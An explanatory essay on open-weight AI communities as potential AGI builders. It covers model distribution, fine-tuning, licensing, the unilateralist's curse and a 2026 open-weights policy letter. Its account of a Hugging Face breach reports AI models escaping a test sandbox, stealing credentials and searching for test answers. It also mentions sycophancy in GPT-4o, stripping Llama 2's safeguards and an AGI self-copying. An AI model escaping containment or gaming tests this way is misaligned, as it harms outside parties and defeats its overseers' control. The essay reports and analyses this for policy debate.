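# Open-source and decentralized communities as potential builders of AGI

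## Who the open communities are and how a model passes through them

Open communities are the companies, research groups, hobbyists and websites that publish, modify and share AI models anyone can download. They mostly share weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Someone who has a model's weights can run the model on their own machine and change how it behaves, without an account or the original developer's knowledge. OpenAI and Anthropic instead keep the weights of their most capable models on servers they control and sell access to the models.

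The arrangement matters more as downloadable models improve. Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. If a model near that level became downloadable, thousands of people in many countries could alter it, and they would answer to no common authority.

### Open weights and open source

Journalists and companies often call any downloadable model "open source". In writing about the Chinese company Alibaba, Fortune (2026) used both "open-weight" and "open-sourced" for the same family of models. The two terms differ in what must be released with the weights.

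The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, extended it to AI in version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. The definition requires that anyone be allowed to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. To make those freedoms usable, the developer must also publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". The developer can withhold data that it cannot share if it describes that data fully, but it must list all the training data that is public or for sale and say where to get it.

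By this standard, weights alone are never open source, however permissive their license. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that most open foundation models (large general-purpose models that others build on) are only open-weight. People can run and alter such a model, but they cannot check what data it was trained on or repeat the training.

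### The path of one model

Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3.8-27B in August 2026. It has 27 billion weights, which is small next to the largest models. It takes in text, images and video, and it can carry out long tasks such as fixing software or operating a computer. Qwen reported a score of 84.3 on a test of computer use, against 72.7 for Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model. The Anthropic model scored higher on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, with 40.0 against 30.8.

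Alibaba is the base developer here, the organization that trains a model from scratch before others modify it. Training from scratch almost certainly costs far more than any later step, though Alibaba's model card (the description that accompanies a model) gives no figure. The download contains weights and configuration files but not the training data or training code, so the model is open-weight, not open-source.

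Alibaba put the files on Hugging Face, the largest hub (a website that hosts models for download). The model's page there showed 6.7 million downloads in a month. The number of people who downloaded it can't be read from that figure, because automated systems inflate the counts for small models, according to Hugging Face's spring report, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (2026).

Other people then start to change the model, usually by compressing it first. Alibaba's version uses 16 bits, or two bytes, for each weight, which comes to 54 gigabytes, and the program running it needs working memory on top of that. Few home computers have that much memory to spare. Compression, or quantization, rounds each weight so that it fits into fewer bits. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8-27B* page, from a start-up that makes tools for running and training open models, lists the memory needed as 56 gigabytes for the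 original, 17 to 19 for a four-bit version and 11 to 13 for a two-bit one. A good gaming computer can run the four-bit version. The model loses some quality in the rounding. On Hugging Face's *Qwen3.8 27B GGUF* page, an individual offers a range of compressed files, from a 20.75-gigabyte one labelled "high quality" down to a 16.39-gigabyte one labelled "lower quality but usable".

Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new data, takes more work. Most hobbyists use a shortcut called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A model's weights are stored in large tables of numbers called matrices. LoRA leaves each matrix *W* unchanged and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, so that the model computes with *W* + *BA*. In Qwen3.8-27B, a typical large matrix measures 5,120 by 17,408 and holds about 89 million numbers. If *B* has 32 columns and *A* has 32 rows, the two together hold about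 720,000 numbers, less than one percent as many. If the user also compresses the original weights to four bits each, the job fits on a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, according to Unsloth's *Qwen3.8 Fine-tuning Guide*. Unsloth also offers notebooks that run for free on Kaggle, a data-science site. Training all the weights takes about four times the memory. NVIDIA's *Fine-Tune Qwen3.8-27B* recipe does this with a set of medical images and questions, using eight graphics processors.

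A small fine-tune by a user called rico03 shows how little one person needs to try modifying a model. The aim was to make Qwen3.8-27B reason in the style of Anthropic's Claude Opus. According to rico03's model card, which the model-hosting company FriendliAI also carries, the run took 53 minutes on one rented data-center processor, used about 2,700 examples and produced an add-on file of 954 megabytes. rico03 acknowledges that this was a trial covering about an eighth of the data, that nobody has benchmarked the result, and that the reasoning in most of the examples is a reconstruction rather than Claude's own. At the same pace, one full pass through the data would take about seven hours.

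Merging takes even less compute, because it involves no training. Another model card on FriendliAI describes a blend of Qwen3.8-27B with its predecessor, Qwen3.6-27B. The two models' matrices have the same names and shapes, so whoever merged them could take a weighted average of each pair of corresponding numbers, with the newer model counting for more. The result is a set of weights that Alibaba never trained or tested.

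Redistributing a model takes little more than the time to upload it, and it happens at every stage. Unsloth's copy of *Qwen3.8-27B* on Hugging Face drew about 50,000 downloads in a month, a small fraction of the original's. People also build on the copies. DanielTobi0's *qwen3.8-27b-merged* is a fine-tune of Unsloth's copy, two steps removed from Alibaba's release, and FenomAI's *Qwen3.8-27B-GGUF* is a compressed version whose description repeats Unsloth's text.

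Everything produced in these ways is a derivative, and counts of derivatives vary widely. Alibaba told Fortune that its models had more than 300,000. A summer 2026 Hugging Face report, quoted by Constellation Research, put the number for Alibaba at 151,448, with 180 to 210 new ones appearing each day. The gap is probably due in part to what people count. In March, Hugging Face found about 113,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on one count and more than 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag.

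An individual can distribute a very large model without being able to run it. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI put the weights of its flagship model on Hugging Face in November 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists 2.8 trillion weights, about a hundred times as many as Qwen3.8-27B has. In *Kimi-K3 GGUF*, a hobbyist, GrEarl, had already compressed an earlier model in the series to under three bits per weight, but it still took up 865 gibibytes in 94 files. GrEarl does not own enough hardware to run the compressed model and relied on other users to test it.

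### Who takes part

Companies train nearly all the base models that matter here. Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Meta, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI have all released weights, for different reasons that they do not always explain. Alibaba plans to sell a hosted version of Qwen3.8-27B with extra features, so the free weights may work partly as advertising. Its models are downloaded far more than those of its American rivals. Fortune reported more than 3 billion downloads for Alibaba's models over six months, against 418 million for Google's and 227 million for Meta's in 2026.

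Nonprofit research groups are fewer and have much less money. The best known, EleutherAI, began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord who wanted an open counterpart to OpenAI's GPT-3. They assembled a large public dataset, trained models of up to 20 billion weights and later set up a nonprofit institute. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data and code behind its OLMo models as well as the weights, so OLMo is much closer than Qwen to open source in the strict sense.

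Hobbyists and small collectives do most of the compressing and adapting. In Hugging Face's figures, developers unaffiliated with a company or institution accounted for 17 percent of downloads before 2022 and 39 percent in 2025, while industry's share fell from around 70 percent to 37 percent. This growth came largely from people who repackage models others trained, so it reflects who distributes models more than who creates them. The 200 most popular models, about 0.01 percent of the total, received almost half of all downloads, and about half of the models on the site had fewer than 200 downloads each.

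Nearly all of these people meet on the same website, Hugging Face. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of 851,000 models, describes it as the main global platform for sharing open weights since 2019. Nvidia, the chip company, has agreed to buy the site. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the site had more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 18 million users that September, up from about 2 million models and 13 million users in 2025. Smaller hubs serve particular groups, such as Civitai for people who generate images.

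Blockchain projects aim to train or run models without a central operator. Groups such as Bittensor and Nous Research build networks in which strangers contribute computing power. They coordinate the work through a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single participant controls, and many pay contributors in a digital currency. In a permissionless network, anyone can join without approval.

### Maintainers, licenses and forks

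A company that serves a closed model can undo a release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) gives the example of an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025. Outside testers found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version for everyone. OpenAI can't do this with gpt-oss-120b, because it published the weights and people download them more than 3 million times a month. Those copies would still work if OpenAI deleted its own download page.

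Open projects have people in charge. Maintainers decide which changes enter the official version of a piece of software, and whoever holds an account on a hub decides what appears under that account's name. They can refuse a contribution or take down a file, but they have no say over what others do with existing copies.

The license is supposed to reach further. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Developers stated a license for 85 percent of them, but only 21 percent had an acceptable use policy, a list of things that users must not do with the model. The most common license was Apache 2.0, which also covers Qwen3.8-27B. It gives everyone broad rights to use, modify and redistribute the model, and nobody has to sign or accept anything first. Chae and colleagues argue that this leaves no legal room for a separate list of forbidden uses.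 Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but the model cards and license terms in the sample didn't mention it, so many users may never learn it exists.

Some developers write their own licenses with restrictions, as Meta did for its Llama models. That removes the contradiction but does not make the terms easy to enforce. Copyright normally requires a human author, and courts have not settled whether it protects weights. Even where the terms are binding, a developer usually cannot see what people are doing with a model on their own machines.

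The main difference between these communities and a company is that anyone can fork a project, which means continuing it independently without the original authors' consent. In software, someone who dislikes a decision can copy the code and continue under a new name, and other contributors choose which version to follow. An open-source license guarantees this right in advance. It may require forks to keep the same license, but it cannot restrict their purpose. A maintainer who decides to stop work on a project therefore cannot make those who disagree stop too.

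The right to fork is narrower with an open-weight model. Anyone may take Qwen3.8-27B and train it further however they like, but they can't rerun Alibaba's original training because they lack the data and code, and even with both they would need the computing power. A group that forks Qwen can keep using and modifying the current model indefinitely but has no assured way to produce the next generation. How much this dependence on Alibaba matters is one of the main disagreements about open communities and AGI.

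Casper and colleagues attribute both the benefits and the dangers of open weights to the absence of central control. It lets independent researchers study models close to the most capable in existence, and it spreads power more widely. But a model may also pass through many hands in several countries, which makes it hard to establish who is responsible when something goes wrong.

One safety question is what happens to a model when thousands of people modify it independently, some removing its safeguards and others testing or strengthening them. Another is whether a base developer, maintainer, hub or government could decide to stop work on an open-weight model that came close to AGI and looked dangerous, and enforce that decision on people who disagreed.

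## The view that open communities are builders nobody can stop

Some of the people most worried about AGI think nobody could enforce a decision to stop building it. Even if every large company agreed to stop, they argue, someone else would carry on, and an open community is a natural candidate. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone on Earth, contains a well-known version of the argument.

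### From proliferation to a forcible halt

Yudkowsky argues that the ability to build AGI would spread because the chips that run AI are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. Over time, weaker groups could build AGI with a smaller share of the world's computing power. He expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He argues that if the strongest developers all held back, they would only delay this spread, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely worldwide. He doesn't derive either number, so they are better read as a guess about the pace.

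On this reasoning, a cautious developer achieves little by building an AGI too weak to be dangerous, because someone else will build a stronger one. They would have to align a powerful AGI (make it reliably do what its builders intend) and then use it for what Yudkowsky calls a "pivotal act", an intervention big enough to stop anyone else from building an unaligned one. His example, which he doesn't recommend, is destroying all the world's graphics processors. He says this would take slightly more power than necessary, but he also thinks nothing milder would work. Using an AI to improve public debate, for instance, wouldn't stop Facebook's AI lab, his usual example of a careless developer. And if someone did stop Facebook, "some eager open-source collaborative" could still destroy the world a year later.

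The inference needs all of these premises:

1. Safe AGI is harder to build than unsafe AGI.
2. Once one group can build AGI, many others soon can.
3. At least one of them will build an unsafe one.
4. A single unsafe AGI is enough for a catastrophe, even if safe ones already exist.
5. Laws and agreements cannot hold everyone back.

The existence of open communities mainly supports the claims about proliferation and about the weakness of laws and agreements. These communities publish methods, code and weights, and nobody can sign an agreement on their behalf. Their existence has much less bearing on the claims that safe AGI is harder to build and that one unsafe system could defeat everyone else's defenses. Someone who rejects those last two claims can accept everything Yudkowsky writes about proliferation and still see no need for a pivotal act.

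Bergal (2020), in *AGI in a vulnerable world*, more tentatively describes a similar scenario, in which a very large number of people become able to build unsafe AGI before anyone can build safe AGI. This is more likely if software limits progress more than computing power does, if individuals' computing power grows quickly, and if organizations are bad at keeping secrets. Bergal observed that small teams were then close behind the large organizations and could reproduce impressive results with far fewer resources, as outsiders had done with OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019. Researchers also expected openness, so a company that became secretive might find it harder to recruit them.

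A reader commenting on Bergal's post objected that a few people will be able to build AGI before many can, and that one of those few will probably build it before hobbyists are able to. The reader allowed two exceptions: cheap hardware might already be plentiful when the method became known, or a ban on AGI research might work for a while. The objection seems right, and it narrows the view a good deal. Open communities matter most as builders if the leading companies have already stopped.

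Open communities matter sooner if they don't have to build AGI themselves. In *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, worries about an AGI that a company releases or a thief steals. He notes that Meta's chief executive promised in 2024 to build AGI and "open source" it, and that representatives of DeepSeek stated a similar intention in 2025. A capable enough system might also copy its own weights to outside computers. People with copies would remove the safeguards, as people did with Meta's Llama 2 for about $200 in server fees. Aguirre compares the result to an invasive species, because a freed AGI could acquire resources, protect itself and multiply.

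Yet Aguirre doesn't want anyone to perform a pivotal act. He wants AGI development to wait until people can definitely control it, and he wants governments to enforce this with strict liability, safety standards and the tracking of powerful chips. He and Yudkowsky agree about what would happen after AGI spreads, but they disagree about whether law could prevent that spread.

### Why someone would use it

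In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a general reason to expect that someone will misuse a destructive technology once enough people have it. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far the balls have been white (beneficial) or shades of gray, and a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nuclear weapons were gray because they need plutonium or enriched uranium, which is difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. He thinks even a ban on nuclear physics would have failed, for example because someone who opposed it might have published the secret.

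Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent individuals from doing things that more than 99 percent of people strongly oppose, and there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom defines devastation as destruction at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade.

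The more damage one group can do, the fewer groups need the means to do it before civilization is at risk. Bostrom imagines what a team of five semi-skilled people could make in a year. If they could make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. But if they could make a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, civilization would probably end within a few years, because it would take only one team to release it. Yudkowsky's AGI resembles the pathogen. An AGI that other AGIs could contain would be more like the bomb, and the world might get through a few bad incidents.

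Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He sees little promise in giving up technologies or changing people's motives, which leaves much stronger policing and global governance as the main options. The economist Robin Hanson objected on his blog Overcoming Bias that more governance also brings problems, and that anyone looking for its unappreciated benefits should look equally hard for its unappreciated drawbacks.

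### The unilateralist's curse

The apocalyptic residual consists of people willing to do terrible harm, and nothing suggests that open communities have more of them than other groups do. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) reaches a similar result for people who all mean well.

"The Unilateralist's Curse" describes *N* agents, each able to take some action alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each wants to act only if the action would do more good than harm, but none knows its true value, so each estimates it with some random error. If the action is harmful, most will probably see that. But only one agent has to overestimate the value and go ahead, so the most optimistic estimate decides the outcome. In one of the paper's examples, researchers accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most think publication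 is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

If each agent independently mistakes a harmful action for a good one with probability *p*, the chance that nobody acts is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *N* times. The chance that someone acts is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Take 20 groups that could release a dangerous model, each with a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging the release to be good. The chance that all 20 refrain is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent, so the chance of a release is about 64 percent. One group on its own would carry a risk of 5 percent. The result is very sensitive to how many groups judge separately and how many can act:

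| 20 groups, each wrong 5% of the time | Chance that someone acts |
|---|---|
| All judge independently and all have the means | 64% |
| They take their opinions from four independent sources | 19% |
| All judge independently, but only three have the means | 14% |
| All share a single judgment | 5% |

Open communities can't realistically be fully independent of one another. Their members read the same papers, use the same hub and argue on the same forums, so they will often be right or wrong together. That lowers the chance that a lone dissenter acts, but it doesn't guarantee good judgment. A community that strongly favors openness may underestimate the harm of a release more often than 5 percent of the time. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the argument, treats such optimism as a separate problem that can cause even a single agent to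 err. If three capable groups each had an error rate of 20 percent and their errors were independent, the risk that at least one would err would be 49 percent.

Nobody has measured *p* for an AGI project. One commenter on Bergal's post guessed that an actor able to build unaligned AGI would do so only about 1 percent of the time, because of laws and common knowledge of the danger. At that rate, about 100 actors would need the ability before one used it. Another commenter replied that of the two people he had met who considered building AGI an important goal, one wanted to increase complexity in the universe and the other was "prepared to walk over bodies". The guess and the anecdote are both weak evidence. According to the 2013 paper, the curse disappears when errors have an upper limit and the action is so harmful that nobody could mistake it for a good one. An unmistakable accident with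 an earlier system might bring AGI closer to that case.

The number of groups able to act, *N*, depends on the action. *N* is small for training a model near AGI from scratch, because very few groups can afford it. Once the weights are public, *N* can run into the thousands, and an error rate of one in a thousand among 1,000 people gives a 63 percent chance that at least one of them does the harmful thing. The curse is therefore at its worst after a release. It also applies to the companies that decide whether to release a model. If ten companies each had a 5 percent error rate, there would be a 40 percent risk that at least one wrongly released its model.

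The formula assumes that everyone acts on their own estimate. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers agents who also take the others' choices into account. A careful agent would reason that its choice matters only if nobody else acts, and that if nobody else acts, the others probably think it's a bad idea. The agent should then become more cautious. But if everyone stays silent for this reason, nobody can infer their views from their silence, so the stable solution is for agents with a favorable impression to act only some of the time. With 15 agents whose impressions are right 75 percent of the time, those with a favorable impression would act about 15 percent of the time. By the post's formulas, the chance that a harmful paper comes out then falls from 99 percent to about 43 percent, while the chance that a useful one never appears rises from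 almost nothing to about 18 percent.

Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can reason this way in practice, and they suggest simpler rules, such as deferring to existing institutions or holding a majority vote. The chance that most of the 20 groups in the example are wrong is less than one in a billion if their errors are independent. In one precedent from science, American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to pause research on recombinant DNA, and the pause held until they settled on guidelines at the Asilomar conference the following year. An open community could also hold a vote, but the right to fork lets the losing side carry on. Bostrom and colleagues suspect it would be unfair to let a nation vote on a global project if it means to go ahead whatever the outcome.

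They also concede that lone dissenters have often done good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American study of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action more generally and notes that people tend to invoke the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting. The objection has some force for ordinary software, but less where one mistake could be irreversible, because later successes can't make up for it.

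### When nobody owns the outcome

An open community could also produce a dangerous model without anyone deciding to build one. Different people may train it, compress it, fine-tune it and connect it to tools that let it act on the internet, each thinking their own step is harmless.

Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, a name that goes back to Thompson's *The Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, Ibo van de Poel and co-authors define it as a case in which a collective can reasonably bear moral responsibility for an outcome but none of its members can. Some philosophers doubt that such gaps are common. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) argue that people are "too quick" to conclude that one exists. But even if every contributor to a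 harmful model deserves some blame, perhaps none of them could have stopped it.

In *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (2022), David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus asked developers how they saw their own part. They interviewed 27 people in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa, most of them for about an hour. The group included employees of eight companies, four university researchers and seven contributors to six open-source projects. Widder and Nafus found participants through public email addresses, existing contacts, paid services and referrals, and looked for recurring themes in the interviews.

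The developers readily acknowledged that AI could cause harm, but they almost always thought dealing with it was someone else's job. Those who made general-purpose tools felt furthest from the consequences. One compared his work to making a machine that makes pipes, one of which somebody else turns into a gun barrel. Another had assembled a public translation demo from open-source parts. He did not take full responsibility for the software he had built on, and expected the client who deployed a translation service to deal with any bias. An engineer at a company that served the defense industry was much closer to the users, but was glad that program managers dealt with them for him.

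Widder and Nafus trace this to modularity, which means dividing software into parts that people can work on without knowing the details of the rest. Modularity makes large projects manageable, but it also leads developers to treat whatever lies outside their own part as beyond their concern. Open-source licensing reinforces this habit because it is based on the principle that developers should not control how others use their work. As one participant put it, "can't control what people do". Openness also makes it harder for developers to know who uses their software. One company offered its software both as a free public download and through email sign-up, and a participant preferred sign-up because it let the company know who its customers were.

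Most of the participants worked for companies, though, so shared work diffuses responsibility there too. The difference is that a company has someone with the authority to stop a project. One participant learned that executives had canceled two of his team's large contracts over ethical concerns. Developers sometimes found their own ways to resist. One team kept postponing a project to track garment workers until the client gave up. Another removed parts of a tool that made it too easy to turn face-detection software into software that identifies people. Anyone determined could still train a model to do that, but it took more work. Widder and Nafus recommend considering what a developer can make harder or slower, rather than whether the developer has full control.

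That advice is a useful correction to the idea that nobody can stop these builders, since many people will give up when something becomes harder. It helps less if one determined group is enough. The interview sample is also small and partly convenience-based, and the interviews concern everyday harms such as bias and surveillance. They are decent evidence of how developers talk about responsibility, but not of whether the same people would keep working on a model that seemed likely to kill them.

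### Acting alone to stop the others

The unilateralist's curse also applies to a pivotal act. Bostrom and colleagues include cases where any one agent can spoil what the rest want to do. The mathematics is the same with the sign reversed, so the most pessimistic agent decides the outcome. A developer considering destroying the world's graphics processors would have to judge both that everyone else's projects were deadly and that its own AGI was safe enough to use. If Yudkowsky's leading developer and its five followers each had an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly concluding that they should act, there would be about a 26 percent chance that at least one of them did.

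Yudkowsky could answer that the curse concerns only harmful acts, and that a pivotal act would be good if the alternative were extinction. That is correct, but each developer would have to decide alone, under pressure and probably in secret, whether the alternative really was extinction. The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced a similar choice in 1939, when he realized that uranium could produce an enormously powerful explosion. He first vowed to tell no one. After war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

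Other countries might respond before they know whether the developer was right. *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* argues that even a well-aligned AGI would impose its makers' values on people who never agreed to them, and that many of those people, perhaps including nuclear-armed states, could treat its use as an attack. Aguirre's proposal for a collective decision would avoid that danger only if governments could enforce the decision on people who had voted against it and already had the weights.

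## The view that openness is the safer path

Yudkowsky and Bostrom want to keep a dangerous technology from spreading. Many people in open communities are more afraid that a few companies or governments will control AI and nobody else will be able to check what they do with it. Much of their case comes from the free software movement of the 1980s, though some of that movement's arguments apply to AI better than others.

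### The older ideas

Richard Stallman, a programmer at MIT, launched the movement in 1983, after companies had begun to withhold source code (the human-readable text of a program) from the people who used their software. His Free Software Foundation counts a program as free if its users have four freedoms, which it numbers from zero:

- Freedom 0: to run the program as they wish, for any purpose.
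- Freedom 1: to study how the program works and change it, for which they need the source code.
- Freedom 2: to give copies to others.
- Freedom 3: to give others their modified versions.

Freedom 0, the freedom to run a program for any purpose, is the free-software freedom that is awkward for AI safety. Under it, a license that forbids weapons work or mass surveillance makes a program unfree, whatever the motive. Stallman likened such terms to selling pens with conditions on what people may write with them. He also thought they would fail where they mattered most, because licenses depend on the state for enforcement, and a state that practices torture would ignore a clause against it. The Open Source Initiative kept the same freedom in its definition of open-source AI.

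Stallman's argument concerns what developers owe their users, and it would stand even if free programs had more bugs than others. Eric Raymond made a practical case in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997), an essay about how volunteers built the Linux operating system. His best-known line, "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", is a testable prediction that with enough testers and co-developers, somebody will notice almost any problem quickly and somebody will find the fix obvious.

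### The letter of July 2026

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) repeats both ideas. Dozens of companies and organizations signed the open letter, dated July 24, within days. The Trump administration was then considering action against open models. The Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 had just come close to the best American models at a fraction of their cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The signatories asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions".

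The signatories make several arguments that people often conflate. Outsiders can inspect an open model and help fix it. Defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers' own. Competition lowers prices and spreads the gains. If only a few closed models have the most advanced capabilities, each becomes a single point of failure, and a few providers control a critical technology. The signatories concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

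Reports differ on whether OpenAI signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), because the list of signatories kept growing. Nvidia's copy of the first version lists 25, without OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Constantin's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026) reported their absence on July 24, but Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), datelined the same day, counted 32 signatories, including OpenAI. Google joined over the weekend. By August 3 the list had more than 270 signatories, including Amazon, SpaceX, EleutherAI and Nous Research, but not Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes Anthropic as the only leading lab that declined.

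### Inspection

EleutherAI made the inspection argument for AI well before the letter. When it released its 20-billion-weight model in 2022, Sid Black and colleagues wrote in *GPT-NeoX-20B* that only large organizations had access to the most powerful language models, and that those organizations had far fewer people working on ethics and alignment than on new capabilities. Public weights would let independent researchers and small labs study a large model directly. Black and colleagues thought the release would do little to speed up the race, because the organizations working hardest on capabilities already had stronger models of their own.

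That last step works only for a model well behind the frontier (the most capable models of the time). It does not support releasing a model at the frontier, and a near-AGI model might be one. Connor Leahy, an EleutherAI co-founder, defended such releases in 2021 on similar grounds but has since campaigned for a halt to the development of superintelligence.

The signatories of the letter also compare open weights to open-source software, where they believe transparency has proved more secure than secrecy. *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* (2026), a commentary published on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, objects that the comparison fails because nobody can read weights the way a programmer reads code. A download of Qwen3.8-27B contains 27 billion numbers, and reading them doesn't reveal what the model will do when someone asks for help with a crime. The commentary concludes that the signatories have replaced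 "people can read it, so it is safe" with "people can test it, so it is safe" without saying so.

Testing is still useful. A researcher with the weights can watch the model's internal calculations, retrain it to see whether its safeguards survive, and publish the results without asking the developer. Open communities have produced safety tools this way. A customer of a closed model usually sees only its answers, on terms the developer can change. But a test finds only the behavior it provokes, so a model could pass many tests and still act dangerously in a situation nobody tried.

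Raymond's claim also has limits in ordinary software. The Heartbleed bug was in the public code of OpenSSL, an encryption program used by a large share of websites, for two years before researchers found it in 2014. Few people had been looking at the code. A fix came out at once, but it protected only the servers on which it was installed. The security researcher Robert Graham scanned the internet and found about 600,000 vulnerable servers at first and still more than 300,000 two months later.

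The problem is worse for models because, unlike a patch to OpenSSL, a safer version of a model often protects someone other than the person who installs it. A person who wants help with an attack has an incentive to keep the old weights, and the developer cannot recall them. Finding flaws in the open therefore helps most with future models and with users who want to be careful, but does little to stop someone who already has a copy and intends to misuse it.

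### Defense, and the break-in at Hugging Face

A security breach tested the argument about defense the week before the letter appeared. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the system got in through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. It reached a limited set of internal datasets, but the company found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

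Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion. Staff then had to use a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the intruder had done. They first tried leading commercial models, but the log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

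So the company ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Z.ai, on its own machines. Staff used it to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. They did in hours what would usually take days, and none of the attack data or exposed credentials left the company's systems. The headline of Shen (2026), *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*, gives GLM-5.2 more credit than Hugging Face's own account does. In that account, the model analyzed the attack, while the company's teams closed the hole, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials.

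Hugging Face did not yet know whose model had attacked it. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the attack came from its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability and had reduced their tendency to refuse such tasks. The models escaped the test environment and searched Hugging Face's database for the test's solutions. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said the incident showed that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret".

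The incident does support part of the letter. A closed model in its developer's own laboratory harmed an outside company, so keeping weights private is not enough to make a model safe. A defender who relies on someone else's model can also lose access to it during an emergency. Hugging Face concluded that defenders should have a capable model ready to run on their own machines, but added that this was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

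The attack on Hugging Face is much weaker evidence that open weights help defenders more than attackers. An attacker could run GLM-5.2 on private machines just as Hugging Face did, with no provider to block the requests. Hugging Face also may not have needed public weights. After the attack, OpenAI admitted it to a program that gives vetted defenders fuller access to OpenAI's models. If Hugging Face had joined earlier, a hosted model might have done the same analysis, though the company would have had to send its credentials to an outside provider during a break-in.

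Hugging Face is also better equipped than most victims. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) gives the size of GLM-5.2 as about 753 billion weights. One reader of the disclosure asked whether people with little hardware could do something similar, and another replied that four "sparks", presumably Nvidia's small desktop AI computers, would be enough. That seems plausible for a copy compressed to four bits per weight, which would take up about 377 gigabytes. But the victim would need to have the model set up before the attack.

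Whether defenders gain more than attackers probably depends on the kind of attack. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this point in a reply to the letter that Anthropic published on July 27. A company can close a hole in its software within days. Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while a defense would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American program to develop and deliver COVID-19 vaccines. In biology, giving both sides the same model could leave defenders far behind.

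Amodei thinks broad access is at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders. He gives the biology example but no measurements, and the signatories don't measure their side of the claim either. He proposes mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. He admits that this would have to be global to work, and that even the Chinese Communist Party would need to take part.

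### Competition, and who profits from it

The letter's economic argument is easier to accept. Startups, universities and public bodies can adapt an open model without training one from scratch, paying top prices for every task or depending on a single supplier. Amodei agrees that open weights expand access, strengthen competition in at least some uses and give customers more control. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

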